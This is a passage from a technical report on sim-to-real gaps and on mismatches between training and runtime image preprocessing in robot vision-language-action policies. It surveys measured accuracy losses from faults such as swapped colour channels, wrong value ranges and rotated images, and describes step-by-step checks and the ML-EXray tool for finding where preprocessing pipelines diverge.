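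Real cameras can also vary in ways that few people would think to simulate. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimWeaver*, fixed the exposure, gain and white balance of three RealSense D435i cameras and compared the white areas in their images. The difference between red and green varied by about 39 units (on a scale of 0 to 255) across the three. On one camera, changes in the view made the red value drift by 29 units within five seconds. The other two were stable. Locking the settings, which the section on camera settings recommended for a room with constant light, therefore does not guarantee constant colours on every camera.

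A simulator can also deliver an image with no delay, while the D435i takes 30 to 50 milliseconds. Hu and colleagues delayed their rendered images by 40 to 80 milliseconds to imitate this, but did not test how much the delay helped.

### One renderer for training and testing

LIBERO and similar benchmarks usually train and test policies in nearly identical simulated scenes. According to *RoboLab*, this encourages policies to fit the simulator's quirks, such as a wood grain or a type of shadow that it always renders the same way. The test scenes contain the same quirks, so they can hide this problem.

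*RoboLab* avoids this by testing only policies fine-tuned on real demonstrations. π0.5 succeeds on about 97% of LIBERO rollouts after training on LIBERO's own demonstrations, but on only 28.0% of rollouts across *RoboLab*'s 120 tasks. Those tasks are new to the policy and many are harder, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the change of renderer. *RoboLab* also acknowledges that its rendered images still differ from real ones.

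A policy can depend closely on its simulator. In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) reproduced results for public VLAs and got three different scores from the same trained OpenVLA model on the same tasks in LIBERO's Spatial suite. LIBERO's files fix most of the starting arrangement, but the simulator places fixtures at random at every reset, so their positions depend on how the software seeds its random numbers. The MuJoCo version also mattered. Versions 3.1.6 and 3.8.1 draw some textures differently from identical files.

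| Random seeding | MuJoCo version | Success | 95% interval, assuming 50 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted for every rollout | 3.8.1 | 68% | 54% to 79% |
| One continuing sequence | 3.8.1 | 78% | 65% to 87% |
| One continuing sequence | 3.1.6 | 88% | 76% to 94% |

OpenVLA's developers had reported 84.7%, and their paper mentions neither setting. The last row is based on 50 rollouts, and the others probably are too. If so, each ten-point step could be due to chance, although the full 20-point difference is harder to explain that way. A new version of MuJoCo can also change the physics, so the textures are a plausible but unproven cause of the last step. On two other LIBERO suites, OpenVLA matched its published scores under the newer version, which suggests that the new textures do not hurt performance on every task.

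If the textures were responsible, OpenVLA lost about ten points to an unintended visual change. A group that trained and tested with a single version of MuJoCo would never have noticed the policy's sensitivity.

### The same code on both sides

Suppose a group trains and tests a policy in simulation using an image-preparation function that swaps red and blue by mistake. The policy learns that red cans look blue and scores as well as it would have without the mistake. It fails only on a robot whose software delivers the colours in the right order. More simulated rollouts would not reveal the problem, because every one would contain the same swap.

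Such dependencies tend to surface when someone else writes new code around a published model. Choi and colleagues found that NVIDIA's GR00T needs the position of the robot's hand as an input, but that only an internal version of SimplerEnv, the simulator it was tested in, supplied this. In the public version, GR00T's success rate fell from 30–55% to zero.

Simulation can also reveal a mismatch if someone deliberately changes the settings at test time. Hwang and colleagues did this with public versions of X-VLA and π0.5, switching eight settings between two levels:

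- JPEG compression at quality 95
- rendering at 360 pixels
- a central crop at a scale of 0.9
- the number of actions carried out before the policy computes new ones
- the number of steps used to generate an action
- lower numerical precision
- a gripper command that is either fully open or fully closed
- noise in the robot's position readings

Testing every combination would take 2⁸ = 256 configurations. The group ran a balanced quarter of them, 64, with 120 rollouts each, or 7,680 per policy. Each setting is at its changed level in half of the configurations, so

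effect of a setting = mean success in the 32 configurations with the change − mean success in the other 32

The number of actions per computation had by far the largest effect, but the direction differed between policies. Cutting it from 30 to 5 lowered X-VLA's success by 24.9 percentage points, while cutting it from 50 to 5 raised π0.5's by 5.4 points. Acting on fresher images therefore does not help every policy. X-VLA's success ranged from 46.7% to 97.5% across the 64 configurations, while repeating a test with new random seeds changed its score by only about 0.7 points.

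The wrong value can also come from the model's own configuration. π0.5 succeeded in 391 of 400 rollouts with the documented command, which uses 10 actions per computation, but in 365 of 400 with the 50 set in its configuration.

JPEG compression, render size and cropping all mattered less than the number of actions. This is only mildly reassuring, because compression at quality 95 is barely visible and none of the eight settings swaps colours or turns the image upside down.

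### Where simulation overstates a change in light

A simulated lighting test changes the rendered image directly, without automatic exposure. In the SO-101 study, automatic exposure probably compensated for most of the change in lighting. Cowling suggests this difference may partly explain why simulated benchmarks rank lighting as more damaging than some real-robot tests do.

A simple calculation shows how much an ideal camera could cancel. Before tone mapping, a surface that reflects a share ρ of one colour has the brightness L · ρ under a lamp of strength L in that colour. Exposure and white balance together multiply each colour by its own factor. If the camera sets that factor to k / L, the reading becomes

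(k / L) · L · ρ = k · ρ

and the lamp drops out. A uniform change in the brightness or colour of the light then has no effect except through noise, blur and clipping. Shadows, reflections and a second lamp of a different colour remain, because one factor per colour cannot correct different parts of the picture differently.

Pumacay and colleagues give all three directional lamps in their simulation the same random colour, which changes the scene's colour almost uniformly. If the red, green and blue values are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the simulated policy receives a dark, reddish image. An ideal camera would remove the tint entirely, but a real one would probably remove only part of it, because automatic white balance is designed for ordinary lamps.

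Their real-robot results show that simulated lighting tests still have some value. Under coloured light, success rates differed by less than 5% between a policy trained and tested in simulation and one trained and tested on a real arm. But the real test used a spotlight that kept changing colour. A camera's automatic adjustments can do little to correct light that falls on only part of the scene, and they may not settle before the colour changes again. If the ceiling lamps had all dimmed together, the simulated and real results might have differed more.

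The intensity of a simulated lamp is also a poor guide to image brightness. π0.5 tolerated a 500-fold range of lamp intensity (about nine stops) in *RoboLab*, but almost always failed in Liu and colleagues' tests when the image was four stops too bright. The pixel values in *RoboLab* probably changed much less than the lamp intensity, because of other light in the scene or the renderer's tone mapping. If benchmarks reported the average brightness of their images, it would be easier to compare those images with ones from a real camera.

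### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Pumacay and colleagues tested whether changes that are harmful in simulation are also harmful on a real arm. They 3D-printed the objects for four of their tasks, such as sliding a block to a target and setting up a chessboard. They trained one PerAct policy on simulated demonstrations and another on five real demonstrations per task. They ran each policy ten times per task under every kind of change, and repeated this three times. Without any changes, the two policies' success rates differed by 6.67 points.

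For each kind of change, the group calculated R², the share of the variation in real success explained by a straight-line fit to the simulated results. It averaged 0.614. R² was between 0.74 and 0.94 for table colour, light colour, background, distractors, and the colour, texture and size of the receiving object, such as a rack. It was only 0.46 to 0.52 for table texture, camera position and the colour of the object the robot handles.

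Each of these R² values comes from at most 12 points (four tasks, three runs), and each point is a success rate over only ten rollouts. With 12 independent points, an R² of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.83. The points also differ by task, so R² is high whenever the tasks that are hard in simulation are also hard in reality, even if the change lowers success more in one than in the other. Conversely, R² was among the lowest for new table textures, even though average success differed by less than 5% between simulation and reality.

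Researchers also use simulation to predict which of several policies will do best on a real robot. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*. They scanned a real workspace with a phone and rebuilt it using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs that software can draw from any viewpoint. They fitted a colour correction to five pairs of real and rendered images to match the renderings to the robot's cameras. They also estimated the stiffness of a toy and a rope from videos of a person handling them.

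The group trained four kinds of policy only on real demonstrations and saved several versions of each during training. They then ran every version from the same starting arrangements in the real workspace and in the simulation. The table shows the correlation (Pearson's r) between simulated and real success rates.

| Simulation | Packing a toy | Threading a rope | Pushing a T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|
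| Full reconstruction | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Without fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab, a standard simulator | not tested | 0.237 | 0.649 |
| Real rollouts per version | 20 | 27 | 16 |

Leaving only the colours uncorrected, so that they matched a phone camera instead of the robot's cameras, lowered the correlation in all three tasks. Each correlation seems to rest on only 12 to 16 saved versions, though. For the block task, the interval for the correlation is roughly 0.72 to 0.98 with the correction and −0.06 to 0.85 without it. The IsaacLab rope result is weak evidence about the effect of images, because the group had to model the rope as a chain of rigid links and the policies rarely succeeded there.

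Zhang and colleagues also replayed the real robot's recorded movements in their simulation, so neither the policy nor its images could affect the result. The simulated outcome matched the real one in 79% of rollouts for the toy, 87% for the rope and 91% for the block. Some of the disagreement between simulated and real tests therefore has causes other than vision.

The group fixed the exposure and white balance of the real cameras to keep their images consistent with the simulated ones, and did not vary the lighting. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that such a simulation can compare policies while the camera and the room stay the same, but no evidence that it can predict how much a new lamp or a changed camera setting would degrade a policy's performance.

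*RoboLab* compared its scores with those of RoboArena, which ranks policies on real robots. Both put the four policies they shared in the same order, and the correlation between the scores was 0.68. Four policies would fall into the same order by chance once in 24 tries, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

### What domain randomisation covers

Josh Tobin and colleagues introduced domain randomisation for robot vision in 2017. Instead of making the simulator more realistic, they varied the simulated images so widely that a real image would look to the network like one more variation. In the notation used above, the renderer takes an extra list of random settings ξ, such as lamp colour, table texture and camera position, and training minimises

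average over s and ξ of loss( policy(g(r(s, ξ))), correct action )

The policy then gains nothing by relying on anything that ξ varies. But the training data contains no examples of effects missing from ξ, such as motion blur or a colour drift inside the camera.

Policies that move from simulation to a real robot can lose as much as 24% to 30% of their performance, according to *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025). Randomised training is one way to bridge this gap, and recent results show that it can work well. Hu and colleagues trained π0.5 on 200 simulated demonstrations per task, with no real ones. On a real two-armed robot, it succeeded in 105 of 115 attempts (91%) at five tasks with cloth and plastic bags, which are hard to simulate.

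The group randomly varied the brightness, hue, contrast, saturation and sharpness of the finished images, in ranges chosen to cover the colour differences it had measured between its cameras. Without these changes, all 115 attempts failed. The same procedure also includes small rotations and shifts of the image, and it is unclear whether the group kept those when it removed the others, so the lack of colour variation may not fully explain the failures.

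By contrast, they varied the simulated lamps and table textures for only one of the five tasks, grasping a piece of silk. Success rates on the other four were still 83% to 96%. In a laboratory that stays the same, simulating differences between cameras may therefore matter more than simulating differences between rooms.

Varying the simulated room did seem to help when the group changed the real scene. On the silk task, the policy trained in simulation succeeded in all 23 attempts under each of three changes. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with new textures, 69.6% with new lighting and 8.7% with new rotations. The comparison favours simulation, because the simulated training used twice as many demonstrations and varied the textures and lighting. But the method's main attraction is that it avoids collecting real demonstrations on thousands of different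 tabletops, which would be impractical.

Randomisation still covers only the ranges chosen for it. In the silk task, the simulated light varied by 0.7 stops in either direction, a factor of about 1.6, so a room at half its normal brightness is outside the range unless the camera compensates. Liu and colleagues tested policies trained on a version of RoboTwin with random clutter, lighting, textures and table heights. The randomisation made the policies moderately more robust, but they still failed at extreme exposures, and their success still depended on the white balance. *RoboRender* (2026), which proposes generating realistic video from simulation instead, adds that randomisation often needs careful tuning and may leave the training images far from real ones.

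Software faults often change images by more than these ranges cover. Hu and colleagues rotate images by up to 5 degrees, which does not prepare a policy for an upside-down picture. They shift hue by up to 0.15 of the colour circle (54 degrees), but swapping the red and blue channels moves pure red by 120 degrees. Widening the hue range would not solve this, because a policy that had learned to ignore shifts that large could not tell a red can from a blue one, and so could not follow an instruction to pick up the red can.

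## How much does a mismatch between training and runtime preprocessing cost?

Preprocessing faults can lower an image classifier's accuracy by anywhere from less than one percentage point to more than 30. Swapping red and blue, scaling pixels to the wrong range and feeding in images sideways reduce accuracy the most, while a different JPEG decoder or resizing method usually lowers it by 0 to 4 points. There are far fewer measurements for robot policies, and nearly all come from simulation. Leaving out a crop lowered one policy's success rate by about 3 points, while images in the wrong orientation reduced another's to zero.

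### Decoders and resizing

A JPEG file stores each small block of a picture as the strengths of a set of wave patterns, which the decoder adds together to produce the pixels. Some decoders use a faster, less exact calculation, and decoders can also differ in how they convert the file's brightness and colour values to red, green and blue. Dakkak, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MLModelScope*, decoded the same photo with two common libraries, Pillow and OpenCV, and found that the results differed at the edges of objects.

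In *SysNoise*, changing the decoder lowered the accuracy of 26 image classifiers by 0.1 to 2.0 points on average, with smaller networks generally losing more. The loss depends on which decoders are used. A ResNet-50 trained on Pillow's output was equally accurate on OpenCV's (76.4%) but 1.1 points less accurate on FFmpeg's.

Many hardware decoders deliver pictures as YUV, a format that separates brightness from colour. Converting images from RGB to YUV and back lowered the convolutional networks' scores by at most 0.26 points, and the transformers' scores by between 0.46 and 1.21. Most VLAs use transformers, so this conversion deserves more attention on a robot than the convolutional networks' results suggest.

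Resizing can change a picture more than decoding does. Suppose the code shrinks an image fourfold, and the image contains a white line one pixel wide on a black background. Averaging over each group of four pixels turns the line into a dark grey of 64 (255 / 4), wherever it falls. Simple bilinear resizing uses only the two middle pixels of each group. If the line falls on one of them, the result is 128. Otherwise it is 0, and the line disappears. With bilinear resizing, a thin cable would therefore flicker in and out of view as the camera moved.

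Two libraries can also use the same name for different operations. Pillow's bilinear method averages over a wider area when it shrinks an image, while OpenCV's does not. In *SysNoise*, a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow's version scored 76.6% on images prepared the same way and 75.3% on images prepared with OpenCV's version.

A preprocessing mismatch may have lost one team a competition. *Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks for Offline Handwritten Chinese Character Classification* (Cireşan and Schmidhuber, 2013) describes the team's entry in a contest to recognise 3,755 handwritten characters. They had prepared the training images in Matlab, but the contest required a standalone program, so they rewrote the preprocessing in C++ with OpenCV. The two scaling routines used the same interpolation method, but OpenCV's characters came out much grainier. The new program also scaled each image before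 maximising its contrast, whereas the training code maximised the contrast first.

The entry misread 5.58% of the characters and came second, 0.35 points behind the winner. With matching preprocessing, the error fell to 4.21%, low enough to win. The mismatch caused about 3,000 extra mistakes on the 224,419 test characters. The team's entry in the 2011 contest had the same flaw, and correcting it lowered the error from 7.82% to 5.78%. Nobody had noticed, because the flawed program had won in 2011 and the organisers' feedback in 2013 matched the team's expectations. The results don't show how much of the extra error came from the scaling routine and how much from the reversed order.

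### Aspect ratio and cropping

Most networks take images of one fixed shape, and cameras often produce another. The preprocessing code can stretch the image to fit, which distorts everything in it, or shrink it evenly and fill the remaining space with black, which is called letterboxing.

Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, measured how much this choice matters for a network that outlines a baby's head in an ultrasound image. They tested a network trained on hospital images 768 pixels wide and 512 high on images from a cheap handheld probe, which were 987 wide and 1,424 high. Resizing the probe images directly to 768 by 512 scales their width by 0.78 and their height by 0.36, so a round head becomes less than half as tall as it is wide.

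The average head circumference was 312 mm, and measurements were wrong by an average of 49.45 mm with stretched images, compared with 16.59 mm with letterboxed ones. Finding the head in a letterboxed image and then cropping around it reduced the error slightly further, to 16.12 mm. The group converted every outline back to the original proportions before measuring, so the extra error with stretching came from the network's poor outlines of squashed heads. Stretching also made the error depend more on chance differences in training. Across five copies of the network, its standard deviation was 12.03 mm with stretching and 0.57 mm with letterboxing.

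The study used only 18 handheld images, but stretching them made the network underestimate head size in every one. Even with correct preprocessing, the error on handheld images was larger than the 2.34 mm error on hospital images. Part of the remaining difference comes from comparing measurements made on two machines.

A mismatch of this kind also shifts objects in the robot's input image. Suppose the training code stretched 640 by 480 camera images to 224 by 224, but the robot's code letterboxes them. An object a quarter of the way down the camera image was at row 56 in training but now appears at row 70, because the letterboxed picture is 168 rows high and starts 28 rows down. For a policy trained on stretched images, row 70 corresponds to a point 30 camera pixels lower. With the camera from the speed section, which has a focal length of 600 pixels and is half a metre from the object, that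 is an error of 2.5 cm.

Cropping mismatches have similar but smaller effects. If the code leaves out a centre crop, everything appears smaller and closer to the middle of the picture. The six image classifiers that Dakkak and colleagues tested lost 0.1 to 2.0 points, according to the results table. The paper's text gives a larger range, which the table doesn't support.

### Colour order, value range and orientation

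OpenCV returns the blue channel first by default, while models built in TensorFlow and PyTorch usually take red first, so the two are easily swapped. Dakkak and colleagues found that this mistake lowered the accuracy of the same six classifiers by 11 to 14 points. MobileNet, for example, fell from 73% to 59%. The fault is hard to notice because many objects are still recognisable in the wrong colours. In a test of ten photos, MobileNet would on average get about six right instead of seven. Confusing the order of the array's dimensions, so that the code treats colour channels as rows, is a more obvious mistake because it scrambles the whole picture and leaves accuracy very low.

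A wrong value range is also easy to miss. A network that takes values from −1 to 1 needs each pixel p rescaled as

v = p / 127.5 − 1

If the runtime code uses p / 255 instead, the values run from 0 to 1. They are all legal inputs, but they describe a different picture. To find out which one, set the correct formula equal to the wrong value and solve for the pixel:

p′ / 127.5 − 1 = p / 255, so p′ = 127.5 + p / 2

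| Original pixel | Correct value | Value from the faulty code | Pixel that would normally give this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | −1 | 0 | 127.5 (mid-grey) |
| 128 (mid-grey) | 0.004 | 0.502 | 191.5 (light grey) |
| 255 (white) | 1 | 1 | 255 (white) |

The faulty code halves the contrast and turns black into mid-grey, so the network effectively receives a washed-out photo. The opposite mistake, giving pixel values from −1 to 1 to a network trained on values from 0 to 1, doubles the contrast and makes the darker half of the picture negative, which no training image contained. However, Dakkak and colleagues found that changing the order of normalisation and conversion to decimal numbers altered some individual answers but changed overall accuracy by at most 0.02 points.

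Qiu and colleagues introduced one preprocessing fault at a time into an Android app and tested several common classifiers on ImageNet photos. A different resizing method changed accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points, the wrong channel order lowered it by 7 to 19, and the wrong range of pixel values lowered it by up to 20. Rotating the image by 90 degrees lowered it by 21 to 39 points, even though most of these models had been trained partly on altered images, such as randomly rotated or flipped ones.

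Object detectors lost less. The wrong channel order or range lowered their mean average precision (mAP) by up to 4 points. mAP, the usual score for detectors, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the predicted boxes and labels match the real objects.

| Fault | Loss in classification (points of accuracy) | Loss in detection (points of mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Different decoder | 0.1 to 2.0 (*SysNoise*) | Under 0.1 (*SysNoise*) |
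| Conversion to YUV and back | 0.05 to 1.2 (*SysNoise*) | 0.1 to 0.4 (*SysNoise*) |
| Different resizing method | 1 to 3 (Qiu and colleagues); 0.2 to 4.0 (*SysNoise*) | 0.1 (Qiu and colleagues); 0.4 to 1.1 (*SysNoise*) |
| Missing centre crop | 0.1 to 2.0 (Dakkak and colleagues) | – |
| Red and blue swapped | 7 to 19 (Qiu and colleagues); 11 to 14 (Dakkak and colleagues) | Up to 4 (Qiu and colleagues) |
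| Wrong value range | Up to 20 (Qiu and colleagues) | Up to 4 (Qiu and colleagues) |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 21 to 39 (Qiu and colleagues) | – |

The *SysNoise* figures for decoders and resizing are averages over several alternatives, and the worst alternative can cause a much larger loss. For a tiny network designed for microcontrollers, the average loss from resizing was 4.0 points and the largest was 9.3. The two columns also use different scales. Detectors in *SysNoise* scored between 30 and 37 mAP without any mismatch, so a loss of 4 points would be more than a tenth of the score.

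### Small faults that add up

A new runtime system can introduce several of these differences at once. When *SysNoise* combined the faults it tested, a ResNet-50 classifier lost 3.95 points of accuracy, which made it less accurate than a smaller network, ResNet-34, running without the faults. A detector built on ResNet-50 lost 10.67 of its 37.36 mAP points.

Preprocessing caused only part of that second loss. On its own, the worst resizing method lowered the detector's score by 3.15 points, and the decoder and colour conversion together lowered it by about 0.1. The other losses arose inside the network or after it. Rounding the size of a pooling layer's output up instead of down lowered the score by 3.14 points, a different formula for the corners of the boxes by 2.39, a different way of enlarging the network's internal feature maps by 1.66, and using 8-bit numbers by 0.1. The separate losses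 add up to 10.56 points, almost exactly the combined figure. If the effects are additive, preprocessing accounts for a little over 3 points.

The effects of these faults aren't always additive. Using 8-bit numbers lowered the ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy by 0.06 points by itself but by 1.09 points when added to other faults.

Common methods for making networks more robust did little to help. Five combinations of data augmentation reduced the losses from changed decoders and pooling but increased those from resizing and lower numerical precision. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, increased the losses for four of the five types of fault, especially decoding and resizing.

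Test-time adaptation, which keeps adjusting a network while it is in use, mostly increased the accuracy loss. The method tested, TENT, makes the network's answers more confident. With TENT, the ResNet-50's loss rose from 0.98 to 4.81 points for a changed decoder and from 0.09 to 3.78 for colour conversion. Only the plain vision transformers did slightly better with it, and only on colour conversion. All these losses are measured against the network's accuracy without TENT on correctly prepared images, so some of the harm may come from the adaptation itself and would occur even without a mismatch.

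Training on a mixture of methods reduced the effect of a mismatch. When the training code picked a resizing method at random for each batch, a ResNet-50 scored between 75.8% and 76.4% on six different methods. A network trained only with Pillow's bilinear method scored between 72.1% and 76.6%. The mixture lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on images resized with Pillow's bilinear method. Mixing decoders reduced the variation between decoders to about 0.1 points, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

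A robotics group could do the same if it has kept the original camera images. If its recording software saved only downsized copies, it can no longer choose the resizing method. But mixed training would not fix a swapped colour order, for the same reason that a wider hue range would not.

### Robot policies in simulation

A classifier only has to recognise what is in the image, whereas a policy also has to locate it. Mirroring an image, for instance, may not affect a classifier's label but would send a robot's arm to the wrong side. Faults that move things within the image, such as a wrong crop, aspect ratio or orientation, may therefore harm a policy more than the table above suggests. Colour faults may harm it less, as long as the task doesn't depend on colour. π0.5 tolerated strong tints in simulation, though swapping red and blue is a more drastic change.

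The few direct measurements fit this reasoning but don't establish it. Choi and colleagues found that OpenVLA's test code applies a centre crop at a scale of 0.9, which the OpenVLA paper does not mention, and that leaving it out lowers the success rate by about 3 points. If both scores came from the standard 2,000 rollouts, a difference of up to about 2.6 points could be due to chance, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Cropping also had a modest effect in the eight-setting experiment by Hwang and colleagues.

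Image orientation had the largest effect. In the test described in the first section, a published model succeeded only when its input images had the same orientation as its training images.

The other faults that Choi and colleagues found lowered success more than the missing crop did, but they concerned the robot's state and actions. X-VLA's success on LIBERO fell from 97.8% to 42% when the code took the hand's position and orientation from the wrong source. OpenVLA-OFT was sensitive to how the code represents rotation. A turn of 200 degrees about an upward axis is the same as a turn of 160 degrees about a downward one, so the model can receive the same pose as 3.49 or −2.79 radians. Using the wrong convention lowered its success from 97% to 83% on LIBERO's Goal suite and from 95% to 56% on the Long suite, which has longer tasks.

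These results don't show that image faults are comparatively harmless. Choi and colleagues were trying to reproduce published scores, and they reported the mistakes that came up along the way. Neither they nor the other robot studies discussed here deliberately tested a swapped colour order or a wrong value range. It is therefore unknown how much performance a modern VLA would lose from either fault, even in simulation.

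### Physical robots

There is very little evidence from physical robots. The most relevant is in *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hochedel and Lalonde, 2026). Hochedel and Lalonde tried to run OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT on a UR5e, a common industrial arm, and got poor results. They name inconsistent image preprocessing as one reason and describe this hypothesis as confirmed.

Their evidence for it is an offline test on one recorded episode of a robot sweeping a green cloth. Strong random noise made the cloth very hard to make out in the images, but OpenVLA's predicted path stayed fairly close to the recorded one. When they also brightened every pixel by 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, the path diverged much more. A wrong value range also brightens the image, so it's plausible that such a fault would matter. But the test didn't compare two versions of the preprocessing or use the model to control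 a robot.

Tests on the arm could not have measured the effect of the mismatch well anyway. Without further training, OpenVLA moved the arm in much the same way wherever the objects were, and soon stopped. If a policy's movements barely depend on the images, a fault in the images can hardly make it worse. After fine-tuning, the training curves looked similar even when the group replaced the images with black ones.

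Other teams have guarded against a mismatch without measuring its effect on performance. Before using its robot, *VeloLoop* (2026) replayed six recorded episodes from the raw video through the image code that the robot would use. The predicted arm positions were off by 3.76 degrees on average, compared with 4.78 degrees for holding still. That average does not show whether the error came from a preprocessing fault or from the policy's ordinary mistakes. The Toyota group's normalisation fault, described in the first section, reached real rollouts but did not affect the images.

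A group could test this directly by taking a policy that already works, switching one fault on and off at random between rollouts, and comparing the success rates. This would take robot time but no new hardware or training. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 60% would require about 80 rollouts with the fault and 80 without. That many rollouts is practical, and would be enough for a swapped colour channel or a wrong range if these faults hurt a policy as much as they hurt a classifier. Detecting a 3-point loss, like the one from OpenVLA's missing crop, would take about 3,300 rollouts in each condition, so the effects of smaller faults will probably have to be measured in simulation.

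## How can runtime preprocessing be checked against training preprocessing?

The most direct check is to save some images from the robot's cameras, run them through both the training code and the robot's code, and compare the results after each step. The first step where the results differ is the place to look for a fault. A single suitable image can reveal a constant fault such as swapped colours, whereas detecting even a 20-point drop in the robot's success rate would take about 160 rollouts. Choi and colleagues found the mismatches described in earlier sections only by comparing intermediate values with reference implementations.

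### Finding the first step that differs

1. **Save raw frames.** Record images as the camera driver delivers them, before the robot's code compresses or changes them, and note which camera each came from.
2. **Set up a reference pipeline.** This is a trusted copy of the training-time preprocessing. It should be the training code itself, not a rewrite, with random crops and colour changes turned off.
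3. **Run both.** Feed the same frames to the reference pipeline and to the robot's code, and save the array after every step: decoding, rotation, cropping, resizing and normalisation.
4. **Compare the arrays in order.** Check the shape, number type, minimum and maximum, then the values themselves.
5. **Test named causes.** At the first step that differs, try one correction at a time, such as swapping red and blue or turning the image by 180 degrees, and see whether the difference disappears.
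6. **Fix the fault and start again.** A second fault may lie further along.

Suppose the robot's code swaps red and blue and scales pixels to the range 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1. The table shows how the training code and the robot's code each process one pixel of a red can.

| After this step | Reference | Robot's code | Robot's code with the colour order fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | 200, 40, 30 | 30, 40, 200 | 200, 40, 30 |
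| Cropping and resizing | 200, 40, 30 | 30, 40, 200 | 200, 40, 30 |
| Normalisation | 0.57, −0.69, −0.76 | 0.12, 0.16, 0.78 | 0.78, 0.16, 0.12 |

Someone who checked only the last row and swapped red and blue would still see a mismatch, and might wrongly rule out a colour fault. Comparing the rows in order separates the two faults, because the colours already differ after decoding but the range differs only after normalisation.

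The training and runtime programs may apply the same steps in a different order. For example, one may resize the image before a colour conversion and the other after it. Their intermediate arrays will then differ even if the final ones agree, so the comparison has to use points where both programs should have produced the same image.

The choice of test frames affects which faults the check can detect. Swapping red and blue leaves grey pixels unchanged, so a frame of a white cup on a grey table would not reveal the swap. A printed card with a red corner, a blue corner and some text reveals swapped colours, rotation and mirroring, and fine black lines on it reveal differences in resizing. Some faults affect only certain frames, such as a rotation tag that only one camera writes, so it helps to include frames from every camera and several sessions. An uncompressed 640 by 480 pixel colour frame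 takes 0.92 MB, so a hundred frames need only 92 MB, whereas saving everything at 30 frames a second would take about 28 MB per second for each camera.

Comparing only the policy's final actions makes a fault harder to locate. *VeloLoop* resized its training images once and stored them, so a test on the stored images could not reveal a mismatch with the robot's preprocessing code. When it replayed raw video instead, the predicted joint positions in one of the six episodes were off by 8.49 degrees, more than the 5.17-degree error from holding still. The policy seemed to be aiming at a different position for the block. The same code gave errors of 2.4 to 3.7 degrees in the other five episodes, so a mistake by the policy seems more likely than a preprocessing fault. Comparing the replayed images with the stored ones could have settled the question.

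If the training code is not available, the remaining option is to try plausible settings and see which works. *Visible Touch* tested four orientations this way, with five rollouts for each. Adding two colour orders and two value ranges would make 16 combinations, or 80 rollouts at five each. It takes less work to run the model on recorded demonstrations under each combination and keep the one whose predicted actions are closest to the recorded ones.

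### How ML-EXray automates the comparison

Qiu and colleagues built ML-EXray to make this check for models on phones and other small devices. A developer adds a few lines of code to the app, which then logs the model's inputs and outputs, the output of any preprocessing function the developer chooses, and the time and memory used. It can also log sensor readings such as the phone's orientation and the surrounding light. The tool replays the same data through a reference pipeline on a workstation, which produces a corresponding log.

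ML-EXray first compares accuracy. If the app is less accurate than the reference, the tool goes through the model layer by layer and calculates

normalised error = √( mean of (runtime value − reference value)² ) / (max e − min e)

where e is the layer's output. Dividing by the range makes layers with different scales comparable. If the error is already large at the model's input, the fault is in the preprocessing. If it jumps at a later layer, the fault is in how the device computes that layer.

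The previous section's example of a wrong value range shows how this works. Pixels of 0, 128 and 255 should become −1, 0.004 and 1, but the faulty code produces 0, 0.502 and 1. The three errors are 1, 0.498 and 0, so

√( (1² + 0.498² + 0²) / 3 ) ≈ 0.65

The reference values cover a range of 2, so the normalised error is about 0.32. Dividing by the faulty values' range, which is only 1, would give 0.65 again, so it is best to always use the reference's range. The error also depends on the image. With the range fixed at 2, an entirely white image gives an error of zero, because both formulas turn 255 into 1, and an entirely black one gives 0.5.

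To identify the cause, the developer writes assertions, which are short functions that each test for one fault. In Qiu and colleagues' example, the function compares the two arrays. If they differ, it swaps red and blue in the app's version and compares again. If the arrays now match, it reports a colour-order fault. Logging and testing a preprocessing step takes four lines of code with ML-EXray and 25 without it.

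That example works only if nothing but the colour order is wrong. It uses NumPy's standard test for near-equality, whose default tolerance is much smaller than one grey level. If the app also uses a different decoder, the arrays will still differ slightly after the colour channels are swapped, and the function will report nothing. A safer version would report the error before and after each correction. A fall from 0.3 to 0.002 after the swap, for example, would identify the wrong colour order even without an exact match.

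Logging adds little enough overhead to leave on during normal use. On two Pixel phones, it added at most 3 milliseconds per frame and about 4 MB of memory. Running time rose by up to 2.3% on the main processor and 15% on the faster graphics chip. The log takes only 0.41 KB per frame, far too little to hold the image, which takes about 150 KB as an uncompressed 224 by 224 pixel colour picture. A robot that also saves frames for replay needs much more storage.

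Checking every layer takes longer. Logging them on a phone took between 14 seconds and nearly two minutes, depending on the model, and produced logs of 44 to 478 MB. Comparing two such logs on a workstation took a few seconds. The check is practical before deployment or after an update, but not while a robot is moving.

The layer check found faults that a preprocessing check would have missed. Two compressed versions of the MobileNet classifier had 0% accuracy on a phone. In one, the error jumped at the second layer. Qiu and colleagues traced this to a bug in the phone software's fast version of depthwise convolution, a common operation. In the other, the error peaked at every average-pooling layer. TensorFlow's developers had not known about either problem.

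### How large a difference is harmless?

Training and runtime pipelines rarely produce identical arrays, even when both are correct, because decoders and resizing methods differ slightly. A tolerance of zero would flag every change of library, while one that is too loose could hide a real fault. It helps to set a separate tolerance for each step and to run each step of the robot's code on the reference pipeline's output from the previous step, so that a small difference in decoding doesn't affect every later comparison.

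| Step | Expected difference between sound versions | Suitable tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Channel order, rotation, cropping | None, because these only move or remove whole numbers | Zero |
| Decoding | A few grey levels, mostly at the edges of objects | Measure it between two decoders known to work |
| Resizing | Small if the method is the same, larger at fine detail if not | Measure it in the same way |
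| Normalisation | Rounding in the last decimal places | About 0.0005 on a scale of −1 to 1 |

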